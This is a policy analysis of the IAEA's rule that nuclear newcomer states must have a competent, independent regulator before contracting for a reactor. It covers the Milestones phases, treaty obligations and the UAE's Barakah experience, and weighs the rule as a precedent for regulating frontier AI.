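# The nuclear newcomer rule of regulator before reactor as a precedent for frontier AI

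## Nuclear newcomers, frontier AI and the question of order

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises a country that wants its first nuclear power plant to have a competent, independent regulator at work before it contracts for a reactor, and well before it runs one. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an organisation of some 180 states that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and publishes safety standards for it. Its advice is a sequencing norm, a rule that one institution must exist and be competent before a dangerous activity may start. Applied to artificial intelligence, the norm would mean that a state should have a working AI regulator before anyone on its territory builds a model capable of serious public harm. Whether that makes sense depends on how the nuclear rule works and how far AI resembles nuclear power.

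The rule is part of the Milestones approach, guidance that divides a first nuclear programme into three phases, each ending in a test of readiness. The state sets up the regulator in the second phase, before it invites bids or negotiates a contract. According to the IAEA's summary, *Milestones Approach*, about 10 to 15 years pass between a country first considering nuclear power and starting its first plant. A government that begins early therefore has years to build a regulator, whereas developers train large AI models in months.

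### Who the newcomers are

A nuclear newcomer, which the IAEA calls an "embarking country", is a state preparing, building or just starting its first nuclear power plant. Voon (2026), in *IAEA Says Interest In Nuclear Power Growing As Countries Bolster Energy Security*, puts the agency's latest count at 42 such states in 2025, up from 27 in 2020. Nearly 70 states were pursuing or exploring nuclear power in January 2026, including those that had only shown an interest. Most were emerging economies in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

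Of the 42 states, 28 have yet to decide whether they want nuclear power, so the total makes the field look more advanced than it is. In August 2025 the count was 37, which *Developing National Nuclear Infrastructure* (Haddad, 2025) split into 23 states still deciding and 14 past the decision. If the newer figures come from the same tally, the number past the decision is still 14, and all the growth since then has been among undecided states.

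| Stage | States |
|---|---|
| Operating a first plant | Belarus, United Arab Emirates |
| First plant in trial operation (November 2026) | Bangladesh |
| Building | Egypt, Türkiye |
| Past the decision, not yet building (August 2025) | Estonia, Ghana, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Uzbekistan, Viet Nam |
| Still deciding | 28 states, Malaysia among them |

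The Emirates and Belarus both connected their first units to the grid in 2020. The IAEA's *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025) listed three more newcomers at the construction stage, Bangladesh with two units and Egypt and Türkiye with four each. Bangladesh became the first of the three to supply nuclear electricity when its Rooppur plant began doing so on 17 November 2026, as World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026) reported. In mid-November, Türkiye's first unit, at Akkuyu, was being prepared for hot tests, which run the equipment under normal operating conditions without nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the Russian state corporation behind both plants, hoped to begin loading fuel at Akkuyu in December, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026).

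The duty to have a regulator applies to nuclear plants of every size. Many governments now look to small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, and some hope that these reactors will need a smaller state apparatus. But Matt van Sickle, a senior engineer at the IAEA, told the journalists at Voon's briefing that a small reactor needs "the same regulatory framework, and the same safety culture" as a large one. The 2024 revision of the agency's guide, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power*, covers small reactors in an annex.

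### Government, operator and regulator

Every nuclear power programme depends on three organisations. The government decides whether to have a programme, passes the nuclear law and coordinates everyone else, often through a special body. The owner/operator is the company or agency that owns and runs the plant. The regulator is a public body with legal power to set safety rules and to license, inspect and stop activities.

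The government and the operator have different responsibilities for safety. The IAEA gives the government "overall responsibility", while Haddad gives the operator "prime responsibility". The operator is responsible for what happens at its plant, and the government is responsible for ensuring that there is a law and a regulator that can hold the operator to account. The regulator oversees the operator, but even a good regulator does not relieve the operator of its duty.

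The Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority has used these powers at Rooppur. It issued a site licence in June 2016, which allowed preliminary work such as geological surveys. Construction of the first unit began in November 2017. The authority granted an operating licence on 16 April 2026, workers finished loading the fuel in May, and the reactor reached criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, on 11 October. The first connection to the grid was a trial of 8 to 10 hours at 350 megawatts, under a third of the unit's capacity. World Nuclear News reported that the operating company needed the authority's approval before the next phase of trial operation.

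A gate is a point that a project may not pass until a regulator has decided. Refusing permission at a late gate is hard, because by the time a regulator rules on an operating licence the state has spent most of the money, and a refusal leaves it with an idle plant and a loan to repay. The IAEA therefore wants the regulator at work before the contract is signed, when refusing or delaying the project would still cost little. Bangladesh signed its initial contract, worth $12.65 billion, in December 2015, six months before its regulatory authority issued its first site licence. The dates alone do not show a breach, since the rule requires the regulator to be competent when the state signs, and a regulator can be competent before it has licensed anything.

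The IAEA also wants the regulator to be "effectively independent", meaning separate from those who promote or run nuclear power and free of undue pressure from them. The regulator can still be part of the state. In many newcomers the government both owns the plant and appoints the regulator, so the separation has to be between its own offices. IRDP's *Generic Guidance on Organizational Structure for a Reactor Regulatory Program*, written for countries that are setting up a regulator, calls for law that effectively separates the two functions when a government is both regulator and operator. An official responsible for the electricity supply has a reason to keep a reactor running when its safety is in doubt, and the guidance also warns against giving the regulator duties for the reliability of operations without checking that they will not compromise safety.

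A new regulator will lack specialists in some fields and may turn to universities, consultants or a dedicated support organisation. The IAEA requires these advisers, like the regulator itself, to be effectively independent of the operator. This requirement is hard to meet when most of the people who understand a technology work for the firms that sell or run it.

### The terms on the AI side

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability that could pose serious risks to public safety. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses the term in much this sense and takes it from a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. Unlike the definition of a reactor, this definition depends on the state of the field, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years.

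Such a model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, computers run text and other data through the model and correct the numbers, over and over, until its predictions are good. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

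where N is the number of adjustable numbers and D the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut the text. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can work this out before training starts. The work also takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a few companies supply. For both reasons, people looking for something in AI as countable as uranium tend to settle on compute.

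A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. Copying them costs almost nothing. A regulator that arrives late at a nuclear site can still order a shutdown, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. According to Hatz, Girish Sastry and colleagues, who compare the control of computing hardware with the control of uranium, concede that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

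In a state-backed model programme, a government pays for, owns or directs the development of large models through a public laboratory, a state-owned company or a national computing centre. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute, for example, began releasing its Falcon models in 2023. Such a government closely resembles a nuclear newcomer, since it promotes an activity that it would also have to regulate. But private companies build most frontier models, and in those cases the state's conflict of interest is weaker, or at least comes from other interests, namely tax revenue, prestige and military use.

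An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models, usually without the power to license or stop them. Britain set up the first in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. By the nuclear standard, a state with only a safety institute has some of a regulator's competence but lacks its authority, however good the institute's engineers are. The operator at Rooppur waits for the regulator's approval, whereas an AI safety institute that finds a dangerous capability can tell the developer, the government and perhaps the public, but cannot stop the developer from releasing the model.

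### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear history

Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, studied how scholars use the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA". Works qualified if they were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear field. Hatz excluded works that hardly engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular AI applications. The final set contained 43 works, some found through the reference lists of others.

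Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. One covers the early development and governance of transformative technologies, where researchers study the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists foresaw the bomb and governments first discussed how to control it. Toby Ord argues from the Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that secrets leak, so a country cannot count on having enough of a lead to make a powerful AI system safe at the last moment. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues examine the Baruch Plan, the American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. They expect rivals to reject any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead, and their warning also applies to rules that bind only latecomers.

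Work on international security risks and strategy borrows from deterrence and non-proliferation. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by keeping the ability to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Studies of international institutions and agreements often discuss an "IAEA for AI", mostly to point out its limits: software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI changes faster than institutions do, and the IAEA has had its own trouble with enforcement. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and if governments developed the methods and institutions before they were needed.

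Domestic safety regulation is the newest of the four areas and the closest to the newcomer rule. Researchers in this area study bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Several want a single outside body to oversee AI, with its own deep technical expertise and a view of each model from development to deployment. Akash Wasil and colleagues would import "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that certain risks stay below a limit fixed in advance. Hatz finds this work "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks.

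Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. Writers can take from it a vocabulary for strategic problems and learn which schemes have already failed. It also makes ambitious proposals respectable, because serious people once proposed international control of the atom. Even a nuclear policy that would plainly not work for AI is instructive if someone explains why. This is a sensible answer to critics who think that a list of differences settles the matter, but it is weaker as evidence for any particular policy. By requiring recommendations for AI, Hatz selected for authors who had found something to recommend. And an analogy can stimulate thought without showing that a nuclear institution would work for AI.

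Hatz's review does not mention nuclear newcomers or the Milestones approach, and none of the lessons it collects concerns which body must exist before which activity. Judging by its title, the source most likely to address that order is a 2024 article by S. Cha on what the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations could teach an international framework for AI safety, but Hatz cites it for the IAEA's functions and for the differences between the two fields. In a survey of 43 sources, Hatz could easily have left out a passing remark about newcomers, but would probably have mentioned a developed argument about the order in which they build their institutions.

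One proposal in the review, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", comes close to the nuclear rule in substance. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay out. Regulation would thus become one condition of supply. In Hatz's summary, however, the proposal lacks the core of the nuclear rule, a check that a state's regulator is ready before the chips arrive. The domestic studies also leave open how to judge a new regulator's readiness, because the agencies they take as models already have the staff, legal powers and industry to supervise that a newcomer's regulator lacks at the start.

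## What the IAEA asks for in each phase

The IAEA first published its Milestones guide in 2007, when it expected newcomers to choose a supplier by competitive bidding. Some governments prefer to negotiate with a single supplier, often under an agreement with the supplier's government, and the first revision, in 2015, covered that route too. That revision also drew on the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011 and on early peer review missions. By the second revision, in June 2024, two newcomers that had used the Milestones approach were running reactors. The IAEA added its annex on small modular reactors in that revision.

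The guide covers 19 issues: the national position, nuclear safety, management, funding and financing, the legal framework, safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, the regulatory framework, radiation protection, the electrical grid, human resources, stakeholder engagement, the site and its supporting facilities, environmental protection, emergency preparedness, nuclear security, the fuel cycle, radioactive waste, industrial involvement and procurement. The regulator has work to do under several of these besides the regulatory framework. A government works on all 19 in every phase. At the end of Phase 1 it should be ready to commit to a programme, at the end of Phase 2 to invite bids or negotiate a contract, and at the end of Phase 3 to operate the plant. It reaches the milestone at the end of each phase when it has finished the work, however long that takes.

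The IAEA's estimate of 10 to 15 years for the whole process is on the optimistic side. Its 2020 safety guide, *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* (SSG-16), ties that estimate to "optimum conditions". The guide also gives average lengths of one to three years for Phase 1, three to seven for Phase 2 and seven to ten for Phase 3, which add up to between 11 and 20 years. On these figures, a regulator founded at the start of Phase 2 has three to seven years to prepare for the contract, and ten to seventeen before the plant runs.

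### Phase 1: finding the leaders

In Phase 1 the government studies whether it wants nuclear power, and it does not yet need a nuclear regulator. It sets up a coordinating body, which the IAEA calls a nuclear energy programme implementing organization, to write the report on which the government will base its decision. If the report favours nuclear power, it should include a plan for an effectively independent regulator. The plan should cover the regulator's legal powers, staff and funding, and set a timetable that matches the rest of the programme.

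The government should also identify the regulator's future senior managers, who start learning about nuclear regulation before the regulator exists and must take up their posts early in Phase 2. The IAEA looks for people of recognised competence in a field such as nuclear technology, law or public administration. It warns that a regulator whose leaders seem to owe their jobs to politics will struggle to keep the confidence of its own staff, let alone outsiders.

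Most newcomers already have a body that regulates radiation in medicine, industry and research. The government can enlarge that body or create a new one. Enlarging it requires fewer specialists, who are scarce, but the IAEA cautions that nuclear power is far more complex to regulate than radiation sources.

One piece of the IAEA's advice could weaken the regulator's independence. The agency suggests that a core group of future leaders might work in the coordinating body during Phase 1 and then move to the regulator and the operator. This passes on knowledge that a small country can hardly do without, but an official who helped to plan a programme may find it hard to refuse it a licence. The regulator also remains part of the coordination throughout, and in the later phases the coordinating body is responsible for keeping up momentum and making sure that everyone understands the reasons for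 going nuclear. The IAEA insists that the regulator keep its full independence while it takes part.

### Phase 2: a working regulator before the contract

Phase 2 begins when the government decides to go ahead. Early in the phase, the government should establish the regulator and fill its senior posts. Before it invites bids, it should have passed the nuclear law and every other law that could affect the programme.

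The new managers first have to consider how they will regulate. Under a prescriptive approach, the regulator writes detailed technical rules and checks that the operator follows them. Under a performance-based approach, it sets safety goals and the operator shows how it will meet them. Detailed rules take a lot of staff time to write and keep current. Goals need less drafting, but both the regulator and the operator need highly skilled staff to judge whether a proposed measure meets them. The IAEA lets each state choose or mix the two approaches, and advises the regulator to consider this before it recruits, because the choice affects how many people it needs and what skills they must have.

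The regulator then writes its rules in order of urgency. Siting requirements come early because the operator is already comparing sites, and so do any rules that could affect the choice of reactor. Rules on safety management, site evaluation, design, construction and manufacturing have to be ready in time for the bidding documents or the contract talks. A buyer cannot settle a design and a price without knowing what the state will require of the plant, and a supplier is likely to charge for changes made after the contract is signed.

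By the end of Phase 2, according to the IAEA, the regulator should have enough competent staff and money to license or approve sites, review and license plant designs, oversee construction, enforce the rules, and consult the public. The IAEA wants this licensing body staffed and at work before the state has bought anything, which by its own figures is seven to ten years before the plant is ready to run. This is a stricter demand than "regulator before reactor", which a government could meet by founding an authority a year before it loaded fuel.

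However, the IAEA's guidance varies on how much a regulator must be able to do by the end of Phase 2. In one passage the agency wants the regulator to be able to carry out "all its authorization and inspection duties" by then. In another it asks for "much of its required competence" in Phase 2 and the ability to review a licence application early in Phase 3. It also expects a regulator at this stage to rely heavily on consultants. Competence before the contract therefore means being able to do the next job with help. A regulator can meet that standard long before it reaches full size.

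Direct negotiation creates a larger gap. When a government has picked its supplier through an agreement with another state, it has made its main commitment before contract talks start, and the regulator's rules come too late to influence the choice of technology. A state can have a competent regulator when it signs the contract but have decided years earlier what that regulator will license. The IAEA mentions such early choices as an ordinary practice and does not treat them as a breach.

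Money is not the main obstacle to being ready on time. The agency cites studies that put the cost of all the preparation, excluding hardware such as grid upgrades, at 5 to 10 per cent of a contract for two 1,000-megawatt units. Only about 15 per cent of that falls in Phase 2. For a contract of $12.65 billion, the size of Bangladesh's, the preparation would cost roughly $630 million to $1.27 billion, with $95 million to $190 million of it in Phase 2. The regulator would share the Phase 2 money with the operator, the siting studies and the other preparatory work. Fees from operators partly fund some regulators, but a first operator earns nothing until its plant produces electricity, so the money has to come from the state budget.

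### Phase 3: licences and inspections

Phase 3 begins with bidding or contract negotiations. Once the contract is signed, the operator applies for a construction licence and submits a preliminary safety analysis report, the technical case that this design will be safe on this site. Newcomers often buy the plant as a package from one contractor, which then writes most of the report. The operator must still apply in its own name and defend the case to the regulator, which reviews it independently.

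After the regulator grants the construction licence, its inspectors check the work on the site and in the factories that make components. The IAEA distinguishes routine inspections, inspections on a particular topic and inspections after abnormal events, and it wants the law to let inspectors into the plant unannounced at any time. Manufacturers sometimes start making components before the construction licence exists, so the regulator needs a way to inspect that work too.

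The regulator should also set hold points, steps at which work stops until the regulator has checked the results so far and the readiness to continue. It sets up this licensing process in Phase 2, so applicants know in advance where they will have to wait. Hold points let the regulator intervene throughout the project, and a faulty weld found during construction costs much less to repair than one found in a finished plant.

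While it supervises construction, the regulator prepares for operation. It writes rules for testing the finished plant, known as commissioning, and for training and certifying the staff who will run it. Before fuel arrives, it should have the people and equipment for its part in an emergency and should have checked the operator's radiation protection programme. It then approves the commissioning programme and decides whether to grant the operating licence. For up to a decade, its managers therefore have to supervise construction while they build an organisation that can supervise operation.

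### What a newcomer may borrow

Few newcomers could write a complete set of nuclear regulations and check a reactor design from first principles in the time available, and the IAEA does not ask them to. Many look for a proven design that the vendor country or another experienced country has already licensed. The regulator can then study the safety assessments of a reference plant and learn from the officials who did them, as the United Arab Emirates did with Korean safety reviews.

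A newcomer can also borrow rules. The IAEA recommends its own safety standards as the base, partly because they do not favour any vendor, and lets the regulator add the vendor country's rules. In the past, states importing a first plant often adopted the vendor country's rules wholesale. The supplier then knew exactly which requirements it had to meet, and the regulator was dealing with a plant that had already been approved under the same rules. The IAEA sees a serious drawback in this approach, because the newcomer has to regulate in the style the rules were written for and keep up with every change the vendor country makes. If it later buys from a different vendor, it has to reconcile two regulatory systems.

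The third resource is people. A new regulator can use consultants and support organisations, employ experienced foreigners alongside its own staff, and send its staff to work at regulators abroad. The IAEA considers outside help sensible for temporary tasks, such as overseeing the manufacture of components, but wants the regulator to plan to rely on it less in the long run.

A newcomer's regulator can use outside help, but it must make the decision itself. The IAEA says it should "understand fully the basis of all the safety related decisions" for which it is responsible, and have enough knowledgeable staff to supervise and evaluate outsiders' work. If it adopts foreign rules, it should understand the reasons behind them and adapt them to national conditions. The IAEA also warns against relying too much on experts when they disagree about events that are very unlikely but very harmful, and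 tells the regulator to decide cautiously in those cases.

This minimum is harder to meet than it looks, because judging a specialist's advice takes much of the specialist's knowledge. The regulator does not have to repeat every calculation, but someone on its staff has to notice when one rests on a doubtful assumption. Officials from the vendor country's regulator know the design best, but they serve a state that may want the sale to go through, especially if that state also owns the vendor.

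### Regulators that fall behind

The IAEA admits that countries often depart from this plan. In the 2024 guide it writes that the regulator in "some countries" has lagged behind the rest of the programme. The IAEA's *Experiences of Member States in Building a Regulatory Framework*, a 2021 collection of case studies, reports that setting up an independent, competent and well-resourced regulator "often lags" the rest of the preparations. The IAEA's peer review missions had repeatedly found too few competent staff, too little money and independence, an inadequate regulatory framework and an inability to hire outside experts. Regulators also had trouble getting their rules, licensing process and inspection programme ready in time for the construction schedule.

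The cases came from Bangladesh, Belarus, Pakistan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Experts from the national regulators wrote the accounts, and the IAEA did not assess them against its standards, so they are weak evidence that any one regulator was good enough. The list of recurrent weaknesses deserves more trust because foreign reviewers observed them. The list does not give the number of countries affected or the length of the delays, so it shows that lateness is a recurring problem but not how bad it typically is.

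This is partly because the regulator competes with the operator and industry for the same few engineers. The IAEA asks the coordinating body to watch recruitment and to keep the regulator's pay and benefits comparable with the operator's. Construction also produces visible progress, which gives ministers a reason to favour it, whereas an understaffed regulator is easy to overlook until it has to make a decision.

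### Small reactors and a shorter timetable

Small modular reactors will make it more likely that countries set up their regulators late. By mid-2024 Estonia, Jordan and Poland had included these reactors in their energy plans, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA updates SMR guidance for newcomer countries*. Private firms are more eager to develop small modular reactors than large plants, and in some countries investors rather than the government started the discussion about nuclear power.

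In the annex to its guide, the IAEA considers only small reactor designs that are based on well-known technologies and that newcomers could buy by about 2030. It concludes that the Milestones approach still applies, though some parts of the preparation may be smaller. A small reactor holds less radioactive material, so a smaller emergency planning zone may be enough, and the operator may need fewer people. The regulator will probably need as many people as it would for a large plant, because it needs the same range of skills.

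The difference is in the timing, because builders expect to finish small reactors sooner and the agency therefore wants the regulator to build up its competence faster. Some newcomers and experienced countries already recognise each other's licensing decisions on similar plants, which should help. Industry groups hope for common international rules, but those will take time and need agreement among governments, regulators and industry. When the agency wrote the annex, it had no data to confirm that a programme of small reactors would be quicker.

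This part of the nuclear guidance is the most directly relevant to the speed of AI development. When a new technology could arrive sooner, the IAEA kept the order of steps and asked states to build the regulator faster, though it has not yet shown that they can.

### What binds a state

The IAEA cannot require a newcomer to follow the Milestones guide. Experts draft it, the agency reviews it internally and member states can comment, but the agency presents the guide's recommendations as expert opinion "not made on the basis of a consensus of all Member States".

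The IAEA's safety standards carry more authority. The *Fundamental Safety Principles* rank highest and require every state to have an independent regulator. Requirements, which use "shall", rank below them, followed by guides, which use "should". The requirements on regulators are in *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety*, or GSR Part 1. Its Requirements 3 and 4 oblige a government to establish a regulator and make it effectively independent, with competent staff, enough money and the authority to suspend a plant's operation or penalise its operator. Requirement 11 obliges the government to provide for the competence of everyone with safety duties. The IAEA must apply the standards in its own operations, and states must apply them in operations that the agency assists. Otherwise, the standards take effect in a country when its government or regulator adopts them.

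The IAEA uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires a state to have a competent and independent regulator, but only recommends a timetable for establishing one. That timetable comes from SSG-16, a guide whose 197 recommended actions concern when a state should meet each requirement. A government that built up its regulator during construction would depart from the timetable but could still claim to have met the requirement by the time the plant was ready.

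Only a treaty makes any of this a general legal duty. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) binds the states that have joined it and covers land-based civil nuclear power plants. Article 7 requires each party to have safety rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement, and to ban operating a plant without a licence. Article 8 requires a regulator that has "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources" and is effectively separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

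The treaty also sets an order. Article 14 requires each party to ensure that a thorough safety assessment is carried out before construction and again before commissioning, with review under the regulator's authority. But the outright ban in Article 7 applies only to operation, and no article sets a deadline tied to bids or a supply contract. The binding rule therefore comes close to the slogan, since it requires a regulator before a running reactor, but the stricter deadline, before the contract, is only advice. A newcomer that joins early, as the agency recommends, takes on the obligations of Article 8 before it has a plant. How much competence its regulator needs at that point is arguable, because the article requires only enough for the responsibilities the state has assigned to it so far.

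The treaty's duties are deliberately general, and they largely apply principles that the IAEA had published in 1993 (IAEA, 2024). The parties called it an "incentive" convention. They report on their own performance and question one another at review meetings held at least every three years. If two parties disagree about what the text requires, Article 29 obliges them to consult, but the treaty provides no court or penalty.

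### The gates in order

The table lists the main decisions in order, based on the Milestones guide and SSG-16. The regulator makes most of them by granting or refusing an authorization, which the draft of the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2025) defines as written permission to conduct specified activities. But the government and the owner decide whether to launch the programme and sign the contract, and the IAEA does not require the regulator's consent for either. It asks only that the regulator be ready before the contract is signed. Because its consent isn't required, the regulator cannot enforce this deadline, which is the most important in the sequence.

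| Decision | Who decides | What the regulator should be able to do by then |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a nuclear programme (end of Phase 1) | Government | Nothing yet as a nuclear regulator; the government has a plan for it and has identified its future leaders |
| Approve a site (from Phase 2) | Regulator | Set siting requirements and evaluate the operator's site studies |
| Invite bids or negotiate the contract (end of Phase 2) | Government and owner | License sites and designs, oversee construction, enforce its rules, and supply the safety rules for the bid or contract |
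| Grant the construction licence (Phase 3) | Regulator | Review the preliminary safety analysis report independently, with all construction rules in force |
| Release each hold point (Phase 3) | Regulator | Inspect work on site and in factories, and keep work from continuing until it is satisfied |
| Allow commissioning with nuclear fuel (Phase 3) | Regulator | Judge the test programme and the operator's radiation protection, and play its part in an emergency |
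| Grant the operating licence (end of Phase 3) | Regulator | Inspect operation and maintenance with its own competent staff, and suspend operation if necessary |

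## How the United Arab Emirates set up its regulator

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) published a nuclear policy in April 2008 and connected its first reactor to the grid in August 2020. It was the first newcomer in 27 years to build a nuclear power plant, according to the IAEA's *United Arab Emirates* (2022). Its regulator did not license that reactor until almost two years after the builders finished it, which suggests that the regulator had real power. But the UAE chose its supplier only 95 days after founding the regulator, which is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's advice to have a competent regulator before the contract.

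### From the policy to the first electricity

The government began work on the policy in 2006 and spent 11 months consulting officials at home, supplier countries and the IAEA. It expected peak demand for electricity to grow by about 9 per cent a year and to pass 40,000 megawatts by 2020. In the policy it promised to follow IAEA standards and to forgo uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, both of which can also yield material for weapons. The coordinating body was the Executive Affairs Authority, an office of the government of Abu Dhabi, the emirate that would host the plant. According to the UAE Government's *1st National Report on Measures Taken by the United Arab Emirates* (2010), this office was "incubating" both the regulator and the operator before either existed in law.

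The federal nuclear law of 23 September 2009 created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) and gave it the sole power to license nuclear activities. On 23 December the President of the UAE, acting as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, founded the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) to own and run the plant. These dates come from the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011); the government's report puts the ENEC law three days earlier. On 27 December ENEC chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four 1,400-megawatt reactors at Barakah, on the coast about 280 kilometres west of the city of Abu Dhabi. Nuclear Engineering International's *More delays for Barakah nuclear plant* puts the price at $24.4 billion. By the IAEA's date, ENEC was four days old when it announced its choice, so most of the work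 on the tender took place before the company legally existed.

| Date | Step | Time since FANR's founding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | Government publishes its nuclear policy | 17 months before |
| 23 September 2009 | Nuclear law creates FANR | 0 |
| 23 December 2009 | Ruler of Abu Dhabi founds ENEC | 3 months |
| 27 December 2009 | ENEC chooses KEPCO | 3 months |
| 28 February 2010 | FANR licenses the search for a site | 5 months |
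| 8 July 2010 | FANR allows site preparation and the manufacture of large components | 9 months |
| 27 December 2010 | ENEC applies for a construction licence | 15 months |
| 17 July 2012 | FANR's board approves the construction of units 1 and 2 | 2 years 10 months |
| 26 March 2015 | ENEC applies for an operating licence | 5 years 6 months |
| March 2018 | Builders complete unit 1 | 8 years 6 months |
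| 17 February 2020 | FANR licenses unit 1 to operate | 10 years 5 months |
| August 2020 | Unit 1 joins the grid | 10 years 11 months |

The UAE took 20 months to go from its policy to its choice of supplier, compared with an average of three to seven years for Phase 2 in the IAEA's guide SSG-16. It took another ten years and two months to reach the operating licence, slightly more than the guide's upper figure for Phase 3. The UAE was faster than average only before the contract, when a regulator is supposed to build up its competence.

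FANR issued its first licence in February 2010. Christer Viktorsson, then FANR's head of operations, explained in Nuclear Engineering International late that year that it only allowed ENEC to search for a site. The limited construction licence of July 2010 committed the state further, because it let manufacturers start on the reactor pressure vessel, the steam generators and other large parts two years before FANR approved the plant's construction.

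### Was FANR ready before the contract?

The UAE invited bids before it had passed its nuclear law, contrary to the IAEA's advice. *Establishing a Regulatory Process, Participants and Rules* (Viktorsson, 2012), a lecture at an IAEA school, describes a year-long evaluation of bids before the award, so suppliers were already competing about nine months before the law created FANR.

The safety rules should have been ready for the bidding documents, but they came even later. In August 2010, eight months after ENEC chose KEPCO, the government listed 14 regulations that FANR was prioritizing, including those on siting, design and construction, and described them as drafts until FANR formally issued them. The bidders knew from the policy that the UAE intended to follow IAEA standards, but they could not have known FANR's own requirements.

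The purchase also helped FANR write its rules. FANR borrowed heavily from the rules of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Korea's rules resemble. The IAEA's reviewers wrote in 2011 that the choice of the Korean design had "greatly facilitated" FANR's work on a full set of regulations in a short time. Under the Milestones approach, the regulator's rules are supposed to guide the purchase, but in the UAE the purchase at least partly influenced the rules.

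Staffing is harder to judge because FANR had started growing before the 95 days began. Viktorsson wrote in late 2010 that it had been developing its working culture for 18 months, so that work began in the spring of 2009, before the law. By August 2010 it employed about 100 people. But even counting from the policy of April 2008, the future regulator had only 20 months to prepare for the contract, and for most of that time it was part of the office that was also building up the operator.

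Whether the UAE met the Phase 2 standard therefore depends on which IAEA passage one applies. The strictest requires a regulator to be able to carry out all its licensing and inspection duties, which a three-month-old body without finished rules could not have done. FANR came closer to meeting the more lenient passage, under which a regulator need not be able to review a licence application until early in Phase 3. ENEC did not apply to build the plant until a year after KEPCO was chosen. By then FANR had staff, contracts with outside experts and an agreement with the Korean regulator, so it was ready to review the application, though too late to influence which plant the state bought.

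The IAEA judged the UAE more favourably. Its infrastructure review (INIR) mission of January 2011 found that the country was proceeding "in line with" the Milestones approach, as the IAEA reported. Its regulatory review (IRRS) mission of December 2011 found "general alignment" with SSG-16, and the team was "impressed by the speed" with which the UAE had set up its regulator, according to the IAEA (2011). But both missions took place more than a year after the UAE chose its supplier in December 2009. The January team had not assessed the quality of the preparations in depth, according to the December report, and the December team did not go through SSG-16 action by action. The two reviews therefore provide little evidence of whether FANR was ready when the UAE chose its supplier.

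### Buying competence

FANR's first director general, William Travers, had been a senior official at the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission and had worked at the IAEA. Under him, FANR recruited experienced foreigners to do the technical work while it trained Emiratis to replace them. At the end of 2012 it had 153 employees. Just over half were Emiratis and the rest came from 23 countries, but foreigners held 58 per cent of the posts in the operations division, which handles licensing and inspection. The board, which makes the licensing decisions, was entirely Emirati.

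Even with the UAE's money, FANR grew more slowly than it had planned. In late 2010 it expected to have 200 staff by 2012, but it ended that year almost a quarter short. *Nuclear Regulation in the UAE* (2016), a presentation to a forum held by ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, puts the staff at around 180. By February 2026, when all four reactors were running, FANR employed 245 people. Emiratis made up 79 per cent of its staff and 78 per cent of its nuclear inspectors, according to Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). The UAE did reduce its dependence on foreign staff, as the IAEA advises, but it took well over a decade.

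FANR relied heavily on contractors for the construction licence. Ian Grant, a later head of operations, recalled in World Nuclear News' *UAE regulatory experience provides lessons for SMR deployment* (2020) that the review took the equivalent of about 30 full-time FANR staff and about as many people from technical support organisations in the United States and Europe. FANR had no fire protection engineer, for example, so it hired one. Sixty people working for 18 months is 90 person-years, but Viktorsson's figure was more than 150, so the two men must have counted differently. Either figure is large for a design that another regulator had already approved.

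Contractors drafted parts of the review, but an experienced FANR staff member led each package of work and FANR made the decisions. The IAEA asks for this division of labour. The arrangement gave FANR's early foreign recruits great influence, because they often had to judge whether the contractors' work was sound. Later applications needed considerably fewer people, according to Grant, because the staff had learned from the first one.

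The government also tried to keep ENEC from hiring all the good engineers. Its nuclear education programme had 166 students in 2011, at home and abroad. Each had to work for FANR or ENEC for five years and could choose between them if there were vacancies. Both employers would offer comparable terms. The IAEA's reviewers praised this arrangement as an example to others. The comparable terms kept ENEC from outbidding FANR for these graduates, but the government could arrange them only because it controlled both employers.

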